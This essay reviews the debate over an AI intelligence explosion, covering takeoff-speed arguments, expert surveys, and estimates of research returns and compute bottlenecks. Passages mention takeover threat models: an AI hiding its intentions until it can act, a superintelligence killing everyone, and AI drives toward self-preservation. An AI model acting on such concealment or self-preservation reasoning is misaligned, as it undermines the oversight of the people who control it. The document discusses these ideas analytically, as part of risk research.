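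For some time, hardly anyone tested the argument. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* called it "disappointing that such an influential argument has received so little engagement". After examining it, the paper's author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, commenting on Christiano's essay passage by passage before talking with him. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), they first disagreed about what the fast view was. Christiano had described it as growth jumping from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. Yudkowsky said he expected growth of about 5 percent until an AI killed everyone, with no period of 3,000 percent growth. Christiano had misstated Yudkowsky's prediction even though he knew the safety literature very well.

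Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse systems would come first, but denied that they would have nearly the same effect. A system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may not have 95 percent of the ability. The uranium pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but it was of little use then. He argued that an AI that could hide 95 percent of its intentions would wait, while one that could hide all of them might act. Regulations could also keep a moderately capable AI from changing the economy much, since faster vaccine design doesn't help if approval still takes as long.

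These examples show that small differences in technology can have large effects, but not that AI will behave this way, because Yudkowsky chose cases with thresholds and Christiano could list technologies that improved steadily. Yudkowsky knew his scenarios were only possibilities, and said he was using them to show that Christiano's inference was invalid.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano, in discussing chimpanzees, had said only that evolution was different, without working out what AI's growth curve should be instead. He also made a new argument. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so the difference between chimpanzees and humans can't involve very many genes. Since those few changes let humans master a huge range of new tasks, some small change in design must make a mind much more general, and AI developers might find such a change too.

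This is a reason to think a jump is possible, even if evolution wasn't aiming for one, but it doesn't show that developers will find the change before less general AI has transformed the economy. Yudkowsky conceded that generality should develop somewhat differently when people aim for it, and that systems such as GPT-3, trained on enormous amounts of text, could handle many tasks with shallower abilities than an animal has. He thought this kind of training followed Christiano's gradual path a little more closely than evolution had.

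In the weeks that followed, both men looked for evidence in current AI research. On October 19, Yudkowsky shared a result he called "an iota of evidence for Paul". In early November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a system reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said that the report, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. One reader observed that Christiano had spent much of the discussion describing what each of them expected, to find something they could bet on, and had made few arguments of his own. By the end, they had clarified their predictions but had not changed their overall positions.

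### Critics inside and outside the community

In these debates, the critics who engaged most closely with the case for a sudden, local takeoff were in or near the AI safety community. Hanson, Grace and Christiano all challenged premises that the case needs. Hanson was a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and MIRI published his half of the debate. Grace ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, and Christiano worked on AI safety.

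Some critics outside the community also engaged closely with the arguments. Benthall and Thorstad examined Bostrom's equation more closely than most people in the community did, and McDermott read Chalmers closely enough to try to prove him wrong. Insiders made mistakes too, such as Hanson's "weeks" and Christiano's 3,000 percent. Their advantage was that their opponents answered them, often the same day, which could expose a mistake even if its author later repeated it.

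Insiders also shared assumptions that outsiders would question. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* noted that even Christiano's gradual takeoff was much faster than in any mainstream view, and suggested comparing both men's scenarios with mainstream ones instead of with each other.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

That comparison took place in 2025. In April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon create superintelligence. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay predicting that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

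Narayanan and Kapoor argued mainly that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, so their case doesn't depend on how fast AI research goes. They also gave reasons to doubt that the research would speed up without limit. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but researchers had stayed with one basic design, the transformer, for most of a decade. They cited a study of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas break through less easily in larger fields. They expected AI to take over more of AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

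In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project called self-improvement the "key point of disagreement". The group agreed that it would not happen in a single moment, because their own forecast was continuous. They wrote that Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody would want to ski down it. They had a good answer to the argument about slow adoption, which was that AI companies can use their own systems at once, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. They said only that crowding around popular ideas was a possible risk in AI research, as in everything else. They also wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor "admit that by all metrics" AI research is going very fast, but the passage they were answering says that the number of papers is growing fast and that it's unclear how much progress this represents.

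The two sides also argued about how fast AI can learn from experience. The AI program AlphaZero mastered board games within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them make dangerous mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expected similar limits wherever AI has to learn from the real world. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from AI needing far more data than people do, and that future AI may need less. The example of teenagers shows that faster learning is possible, but it doesn't show when AI will achieve it.

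Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up confusion about their essay, and one section explains why a middle ground with "AI 2027" is hard to find. The two groups nevertheless published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. That July, some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

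Most of the eleven points the two sides agreed on concern policy or near-term forecasts, but two bear directly on the intelligence explosion. Both depend on strong AGI, their term for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The "AI 2027" authors accepted that until strong AGI exists, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. Hanson and Chollet had argued for bottlenecks of this kind, but without limiting them to the period before strong AGI. In return, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the results won't be normal at all and their view will have failed.

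Each side thus conceded what would follow if the other were right about strong AGI, but neither accepted that the other was right. "AI 2027" predicted that companies would reach strong AGI by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could develop it in a laboratory alone, because the AI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed.

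The two sides still disagreed about recursive self-improvement. According to the statement in Asterisk, the safety writers expect it to lead to an explosion, while the critics expect it to stall for lack of real-world data. Both groups wanted governments to watch for an explosion that a company might keep secret. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI, but that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The two groups said they were working together on measurements that could show in advance which future was coming.

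## Did safety writers treat their critics fairly?

The joint statement of 2025 was an unusually friendly episode. People who doubt the intelligence explosion more often complain that safety writers answer only the weakest objections, blame disagreement on ignorance or bad motives, and change their claim when someone attacks it. The four tests apply to these complaints too, because a safety writer replying to a critic also has to cite what the critic wrote, restate it fairly and address the part that matters.

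### Etzioni's survey

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and presented a survey of his own. On his behalf, the AAAI had sent 193 of its fellows a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages for the 80 who replied, which work out as follows:

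- Nobody answered "in the next 10 years".
- Six people answered "in the next 10–25 years".
- Fifty-four answered "in more than 25 years".
- Twenty answered "never".

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future, so he counted the 54 respondents who put superintelligence that far off as agreeing with him. One of them was Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, who had publicly expressed worry about AI.

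Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered him saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near. Someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years can still want to prepare for it now.

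This dispute was about timing and how worried experts were. Dafoe and Russell never mentioned how fast a machine might improve itself, and Etzioni's question couldn't have measured it. Measuring the length of a takeoff requires dates for both human-level AI and superintelligence, and Etzioni asked only about superintelligence. A fellow who answered "more than 25 years" might have expected human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI in 2025 and superintelligence in 2060.

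Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked researchers when human-level AI would arrive and how soon superintelligence would follow, in a survey from 2012 and 2013 described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They warned that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whatever year people make them. Etzioni had used 25 years as the cutoff in his own survey.

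Dafoe and Russell quoted Etzioni's subtitle accurately and showed that his data didn't support it. They were less careful with the rest of his evidence. They wrote that his headline could have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is "inevitable", but the only alternative to choosing a date was "never", so respondents could choose a date without being certain. They also didn't discuss the 20 fellows who disagreed with Bostrom most, those who answered "never".

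Both sides made personal attacks. Etzioni quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of springing a "trap" and of attacking Bostrom under the pretext of disputing his figures. In his published response, Etzioni apologized for the quotation, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that time would settle the remaining differences.

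### Choosing which objections to answer

Russell later collected dismissals of AI risk in a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019). They include the claims that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. He also took up Kelly's argument that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that "smarter than gorillas" would then mean nothing either, and gorillas would have nothing to fear from people.

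Critics really had made these objections, and the reply to Kelly is a good one. But the chapter is mostly about whether AI could be dangerous and whether people could control it, and has little to do with recalcitrance. That is reasonable in a book whose argument doesn't need an explosion, but it means the chapter's replies don't answer Hanson or the better parts of Chollet's essay.

The complaint about weak objections fits Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) better. The review lists Walsh's arguments against the singularity but groups four of them, including diminishing returns and meta-intelligence, in a single entry. It answers only two by name, the fast-thinking dog and the claim that the human level isn't special. Neither threatens Bostrom's argument, but diminishing returns could.

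Yudkowsky had set a higher standard a year earlier in his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published. He wrote that anyone who wants to know whether an explosion is likely has to consider the best arguments on all sides, not the popular ones. He compared the popular ones to Deepak Chopra's writing on quantum mechanics, which may well have more readers than any physicist's. He largely met this standard with Chollet, as Yampolskiy did with Walsh and Bensinger did with Davis. So the complaint is false of safety writers as a group.

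Safety writers also corrected some popular misreadings early. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) took the risk seriously but denied that AI capabilities progress "exponentially" in general. It predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, and called for research to begin on the grounds that the research would take several decades. Brooks published his attack on "exponentialism" three years later.

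### Who counts as a serious critic?

In a 2023 interview on a cryptocurrency show, Yudkowsky named Christiano as the person who disagreed with him and had a "coherent technical view". He mentioned Hanson as another opponent, but his remark about Christiano implied that most of his critics didn't have such a view.

One reader of the transcript objected that Chollet had created Keras and designed a well-known set of reasoning puzzles that deep learning systems couldn't solve, while Yudkowsky argued mostly in words and analogies. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had written an essay in reply to Chollet. The reader conceded that it was a little unfair to say Yudkowsky hadn't engaged, but still thought it wrong to deny that Chollet had a coherent technical view. Yudkowsky answered that he had "easily struck down" Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem, and that presenting Chollet as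 his leading opponent would be setting up a straw man.

He did refute Chollet's argument from the theorem, but that was the weakest part of the essay. His answer to the strongest part, about bottlenecks in science, was much less convincing. People who dismiss Chollet because of the theorem are themselves answering only his weakest objection.

The remark also depends on what "technical" means, which the reader asked Yudkowsky to explain. If it means having a detailed forecast to compare with Yudkowsky's, Christiano and Hanson both qualify, since each predicted how fast the world economy would double. If it means experience building machine learning systems, Chollet has far more than Yudkowsky.

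### Does ignorance explain the doubts?

Some safety researchers think doubters simply don't know the literature. To test this, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. The term means that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

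Field concluded that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between familiarity with the term and people's answers was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in those answers. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about it, and about a tenth of the sample were safety researchers. People who don't know the term may still have the idea. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

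Field then gave each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news story that didn't mention catastrophic risk. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, the warnings should have changed some minds, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

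Field didn't ask about the intelligence explosion, but Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) later did in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. They recruited many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and related subjects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data.

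These interviewees knew the subject, so ignorance can't explain their doubts, and they named the same kinds of bottleneck as Chollet and Thorstad. Their doubts didn't make them complacent, since 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews show that informed researchers can hold these views, but not how common each view is.

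One interviewee, a researcher at an AI company, found academics "less clued in" than many members of the public. More skeptical interviewees said that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do because they have to impress investors. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being ridiculed as "a bit of a crackpot", which suggests that academics who stay silent don't always disagree.

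Some safety writers also gave objections dismissive labels in print. Russell grouped them under headings such as "Denial" and "Deflection", which describe the objector's state of mind rather than the argument. Field took a classification of objections from a paper by Yampolskiy that is listed in the survey's references as *AI Risk Denialism*.

Skeptics dismiss their opponents just as readily, by attributing their concerns to misunderstanding or bad motives. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divided pessimists about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists".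 Even if Andreessen is right about someone's motives, that doesn't refute their arguments.

### How AI researchers rate the argument

Grace and colleagues also put the case for an intelligence explosion to researchers in their survey. In the survey's version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. In 2023, the median researcher gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

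Two related questions were about what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the median answers, which were the same in 2022 and 2023.

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the intelligence explosion argument broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Will technological progress be dramatically faster 2 years later? | 20% | 20% |
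| Will it be dramatically faster 30 years later? | 80% | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans 2 years later? | 10% | 10% |
| Will it be vastly better 30 years later? | 50% | 60% |

Responses varied widely around the median in the first row. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 percent of respondents in 2016 called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, while 50 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely. All of them had a summary of the argument in front of them, so no one doubted it because they had never heard it.

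The summary differed from Bostrom's argument, though, because it was about technological progress in general and covered only what the loop "could" do. The last two rows come closer to his takeoff, because they are about how soon AI would far exceed people. They suggest that the median researcher considers a very fast takeoff unlikely. But roughly half of that researcher's probability falls between 2 and 30 years, a range that includes Bostrom's line between a moderate takeoff and a slow one. We therefore can't tell from the survey how many researchers agree with him.

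In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explained that about 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 responded, and that the invitation didn't mention risk. The 2023 results are the newest available. In October 2025, she wrote that the results of a 2024 survey were "coming soon".

### From "seed AI" to "capability gain"

A writer can legitimately change a claim if they announce the change and the new claim could still turn out to be false. Defending a weak claim against critics while still using a strong one to alarm everyone else is evasive.

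In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky said openly that his focus had changed. Instead of "seed AI", his term from 1998, he would now talk about "capability gain", meaning how the power of a cognitive system grows with more resources and further optimization. Recursive self-improvement had become "only one input" into that question. He accepted many of Chollet's points as relevant to capability gain, and didn't use the new term to avoid Chollet's arguments.

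Fast capability gain is harder to test than the older idea of a seed AI that improves itself. If a seed AI stalled soon after it began improving itself, that would count against the older idea. But almost any rapid advance counts in favor of fast capability gain, even one that human engineers made, as they did with Go. No one can check fast capability gain without the kind of return curve that Yudkowsky asked both sides for in 2013.

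In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Whether they are right depends on what such a machine would do and whether people could control it, not on whether it took a week or ten years to develop. Someone could therefore reject a fast takeoff and still accept the book's conclusion.

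Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI doesn't include an intelligence explosion among its premises. He argued that capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals will become feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that it will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways. Some of these systems might then disempower humanity. He first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent.

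Carlsmith was making his own argument, not retreating from Yudkowsky's thesis, though a critic who has argued against the explosion may be frustrated to find people still worried for other reasons. It would be fair to accuse someone of evasion if they argued that people will have no time to correct their mistakes because of the explosion, then gave up the explosion but kept that conclusion. The conclusion would need a new argument because, as Thorstad pointed out, slower progress gives rivals and governments time to react.

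Fisher and Severini suspect a subtler evasion. They say some writers avoided the language of the Singularity because Kurzweil had made it sound religious, and they doubt that these writers also gave up its assumptions. They cite *Superintelligence* as an example of how a belief that history has a direction can influence a more cautious argument. This charge is weak against the book's takeoff chapter, because Bostrom gave up Kurzweil's reliance on trend lines as well as the word "Singularity", and his model allows self-improvement to slow down.

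### The 2026 version

The thesis has since become narrower. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They describe a workforce of AI researchers that builds better AI, which makes the workforce larger and more capable, rather than one system rewriting itself. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. They focus on software because new chips take years to manufacture.

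This is closer to Good's machine that designs better machines than to Yudkowsky's seed AI. Ord likewise counts an AI building an entirely new AI system as recursive self-improvement.

Chan and colleagues also say what would make them wrong. Like Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, they make the outcome depend on the returns to research effort, which they call r. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up only while r is above 1, which in Bostrom's terms means recalcitrance has to keep falling. They list four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. Critics from Kelly to Thorstad had raised most of these. Chan and colleagues admit they have no direct evidence on how much the time-consuming steps would matter, and no data on which tasks would stay hard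 to automate.

This revision is forthright, since it gives critics a number to dispute. It has also persuaded people well outside the original group of safety writers. Eric Horvitz, who in 2009 reported the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, co-wrote the paper.

But in one respect the case has moved back towards Kurzweil's. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations of recent trends, which suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. One respondent to Field's 2025 survey complained that a similar reading, which counted orders of magnitude of improvement over several years, resembled Kurzweil's methods. Brooks's warning that exponential trends can stop without notice does apply to forecasts like the one Chan and colleagues cite, though it did not address Bostrom's argument in 2017.

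## Which claims went unanswered, and have they been tested since?

Chan and colleagues made the outcome depend on a number, r, that critics could measure. Several of the claims behind that number had gone years without a full answer. The table lists three claims that safety writers made and four that Walsh, Chollet, Davis, Benthall and Thorstad made against them. The third column gives the closest reply from the other side, even if it came much later or missed part of the claim.

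| Claim | Who made it | Closest reply | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can reinvest its gains in its own hardware and basic algorithms, as people could not | Yudkowsky | Thorstad: easy discoveries run out whoever makes them | Whether research effort can grow faster than the difficulty |
| Self-improvement can have a limit and still be fast enough to matter | Bostrom, Bensinger | Thorstad: weaker systems may be unable to destroy humanity | How far above human ability the limit lies |
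| Skeptics should state their return curves | Yudkowsky | Benthall: a formula for linear growth | Which curves the historical record rules out |
| Intelligence has no agreed unit | Walsh, Davis, Benthall, Thorstad | Ord: one conclusion holds on many scales | How to combine different abilities in one measure |
| Research productivity falls | Walsh, Chollet, Thorstad | Chan and colleagues: r allows for the fall and may still exceed 1 | Whether r would stay the same once AI does the research |
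| Experiments and factories take real time | Chollet, Thorstad | Chan and colleagues: better software needs no new factories | How much experiments and training runs would slow progress |
| Growth must last | Thorstad | Chan and colleagues: it will end, but nobody knows when | How much progress comes first |

### Could AI reinvest where people could not?

Yudkowsky's first claim is that an AI could redesign its own mind, while people have made all their discoveries with brains they couldn't enlarge, speed up or rewrite.

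All five critics wrote something relevant to this, but none answered the whole claim. Walsh pointed out that people's IQs have risen only slowly over the past century, and suggested that "electronic brains" might struggle to improve too. He assumed that machines resemble people in the way Yudkowsky said they differ. Chollet denied that better brains would change how civilization improves itself, and Davis argued that faster hardware only saves time. Benthall came closer by listing what a program could improve without new data or hardware, but he did not say how hard it would be to get more of either.

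Thorstad found "a sliver of truth" in the objection that machines might be better researchers than people, since they can keep track of more knowledge, but he held that the remaining discoveries would still get harder. In a footnote, he explained that he was describing what a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research machines would supply. Yudkowsky's claim is that machines would supply more and more of it. Both can be right, and the outcome then depends on whether research effort or difficulty grows faster, a comparison Thorstad didn't make.

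AI has since sped up the training of AI, though only slightly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms which cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. If every round of improvement saved another 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

The critics paid less attention to the claim that a limited process could still matter. Of the five, only Thorstad asked what a machine could do if it stopped improving early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much a limited process might do. It estimates that the research effort AI can supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, at least 600 times as fast as human research effort. If AI progress slowed 100-fold, AI's contribution would still grow about six times as fast as the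 human one. These figures measure effort, not discoveries, so they don't answer the critics' point that each discovery takes more effort than the last.

### Does it matter that intelligence has no unit?

Ord accepts that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. He adds that even if they agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide what score to give each one. If a system scores 2, 16 and 512 in successive years, its growth is faster than exponential. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same scores are 1, 4 and 9, and growth is slower than exponential.

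Ord then found that the choice of scale doesn't affect whether a model predicts infinite growth at a finite date. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. Two people who use these different scales may still disagree on whether growth is exponential.

This answers Walsh and Thorstad only in part. It defends the most extreme prediction, which Ord considers unlikely, and a takeoff in Bostrom's sense doesn't require infinite growth. It also fails when one of the scales has a maximum. If a system goes from one error in 10 tasks to one in 100 and then one in 1,000, the average number of tasks between errors grows tenfold each time, while the success rate rises from 90 percent to 99 and then 99.9. The number of tasks between errors can grow without limit even though the success rate can't exceed 100 percent.

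Ord points out that METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, behaves somewhat like the first number. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI did tasks of that kind with perfect reliability, but the same AI might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or at creative work.

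### How r replaces a unit of intelligence

The economists and forecasters who took up the question mostly counted researchers instead of measuring intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. These writers could then define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

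Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The time each doubling takes follows in three steps:

1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. The previous doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

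| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 12, 10.7, 9.5 |
| 1 | Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24, 48 |

Each doubling takes more research than the last in every row, including the rows where progress accelerates. Falling research productivity therefore prevents an explosion only if it falls so fast that each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before.

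Thorstad's evidence from Moore's law that productivity fell doesn't show that r was below 1. Transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which makes r about 5. This figure overstates what extra researchers alone could achieve because, as Chan and colleagues note, effort in that study included spending on equipment as well as people. It also measures transistors, which Thorstad argued are a poor guide to intelligence.

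In 2013, Yudkowsky asked each side to state its return curves, and r lets researchers do much of that. A skeptic can now claim that r is 0.5 and wait for evidence. But r measures only part of what Yudkowsky wanted to know. Ord calls the process in these models an "efficiency explosion" because they describe a growing number of researchers of the same ability, not better researchers. He suggests treating it as a lower limit on what could happen, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

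### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. If a program's efficiency doubles every 9 months while the number of people working on it doubles every 12, r is about 1.3. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), then at the research group Epoch AI, surveyed ways of making such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production*, with examples ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software. They called the task "riddled with difficulties". Whitfill and Wu report that the survey found returns to research might be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed from field to field.

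Newer estimates cover AI itself. Ho and Whitfill warned in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions were "shakier than most people realize". Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill estimated r in three areas of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three excludes values below 1. If r were 0.38, the bottom of the widest range, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before.

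Chan and colleagues averaged these results and calculated how fast progress would become if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it. They started from an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

This calculation assumes that r stays the same for nine doublings, while software becomes about 500 times as efficient. Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth would last applies to this assumption. The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much research in the same time. Economists usually assume that they produce less than twice as much, because people duplicate one another's work. If they produced exactly twice as much, the same r would give a tenfold speedup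 after about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, so the assumption about r matters more.

The historical data may also make r look too high. While AI companies were improving their software, they also used far more computing power each year, and some improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Estimates of r may therefore credit researchers with progress that depended on having more computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues also note that the estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, while the number of AI systems that could do research depends more directly on how efficiently companies run them.

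They add that economists have mostly checked these equations against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody has tested the equations with millions of AI researchers working at once.

### Could AI run short of computers?

As the number of AI researchers grows, they might have to wait for computers to run their experiments, because testing a training method usually requires training a model with it. Tom Davidson of Forethought took up this objection to an intelligence explosion in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, and Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how serious the bottleneck is.

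The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computers, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of computers caps useful research, however many researchers there are. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI's help.

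One study estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily companies can replace researchers with computers, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries during those years. A company that can easily replace researchers with computers would respond by buying far more computing power per employee. The companies did, which gave an elasticity of 2.58 and suggested that computers would not be a serious bottleneck.

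Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs instead of raw computing power. The largest runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even though computing got cheaper. They estimated an elasticity of about zero, meaning extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient software wouldn't help, because companies would also use it to make their largest runs more powerful.

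Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. With that ratio fixed, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

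Josephson's team at the University of Chicago gives a reason to take the second result seriously anyway. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), they found that the algorithms that most improve AI at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Chan and colleagues answer that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that AI might learn to do this better. They call the evidence on computing power mixed.

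Davidson calculated that under one standard formula, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. A reader objected that the ratio of researchers to computers had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. In the comments on the post, Davidson called this objection "pretty compelling" against the simple formula and moved toward a higher limit. But he thought it was weaker against a formula that counts large experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second analysis did.

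A ceiling of this size would still allow a burst of very fast progress. Suppose software efficiency now takes 12 months to double, r is 1, and research effort suddenly becomes 32 times as large and stays there. The first doubling takes 11 days, and the first five together take less than a year. The sixth alone takes a year. The five critics mostly left out this kind of limited process. Whether it would be dangerous depends on what AI could do after those five doublings.

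Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. Software would then have to improve twice as fast as it has recently just to match the recent overall pace of AI progress.

People could also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. If every project needs some of those tasks, they limit how much extra copies of the AI can speed up research, and only a more capable AI can remove the limit. An estimate of r based on efficiency doesn't account for this limit. The paper's model omits the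 computing power that experiments need.

### How long must each round take?

The critics' point about factories is easier to answer than their point about experiments. Yudkowsky describes an AI that improves its software without waiting for new chips, and so do Chan and colleagues. But someone still has to test the software, which can take months.

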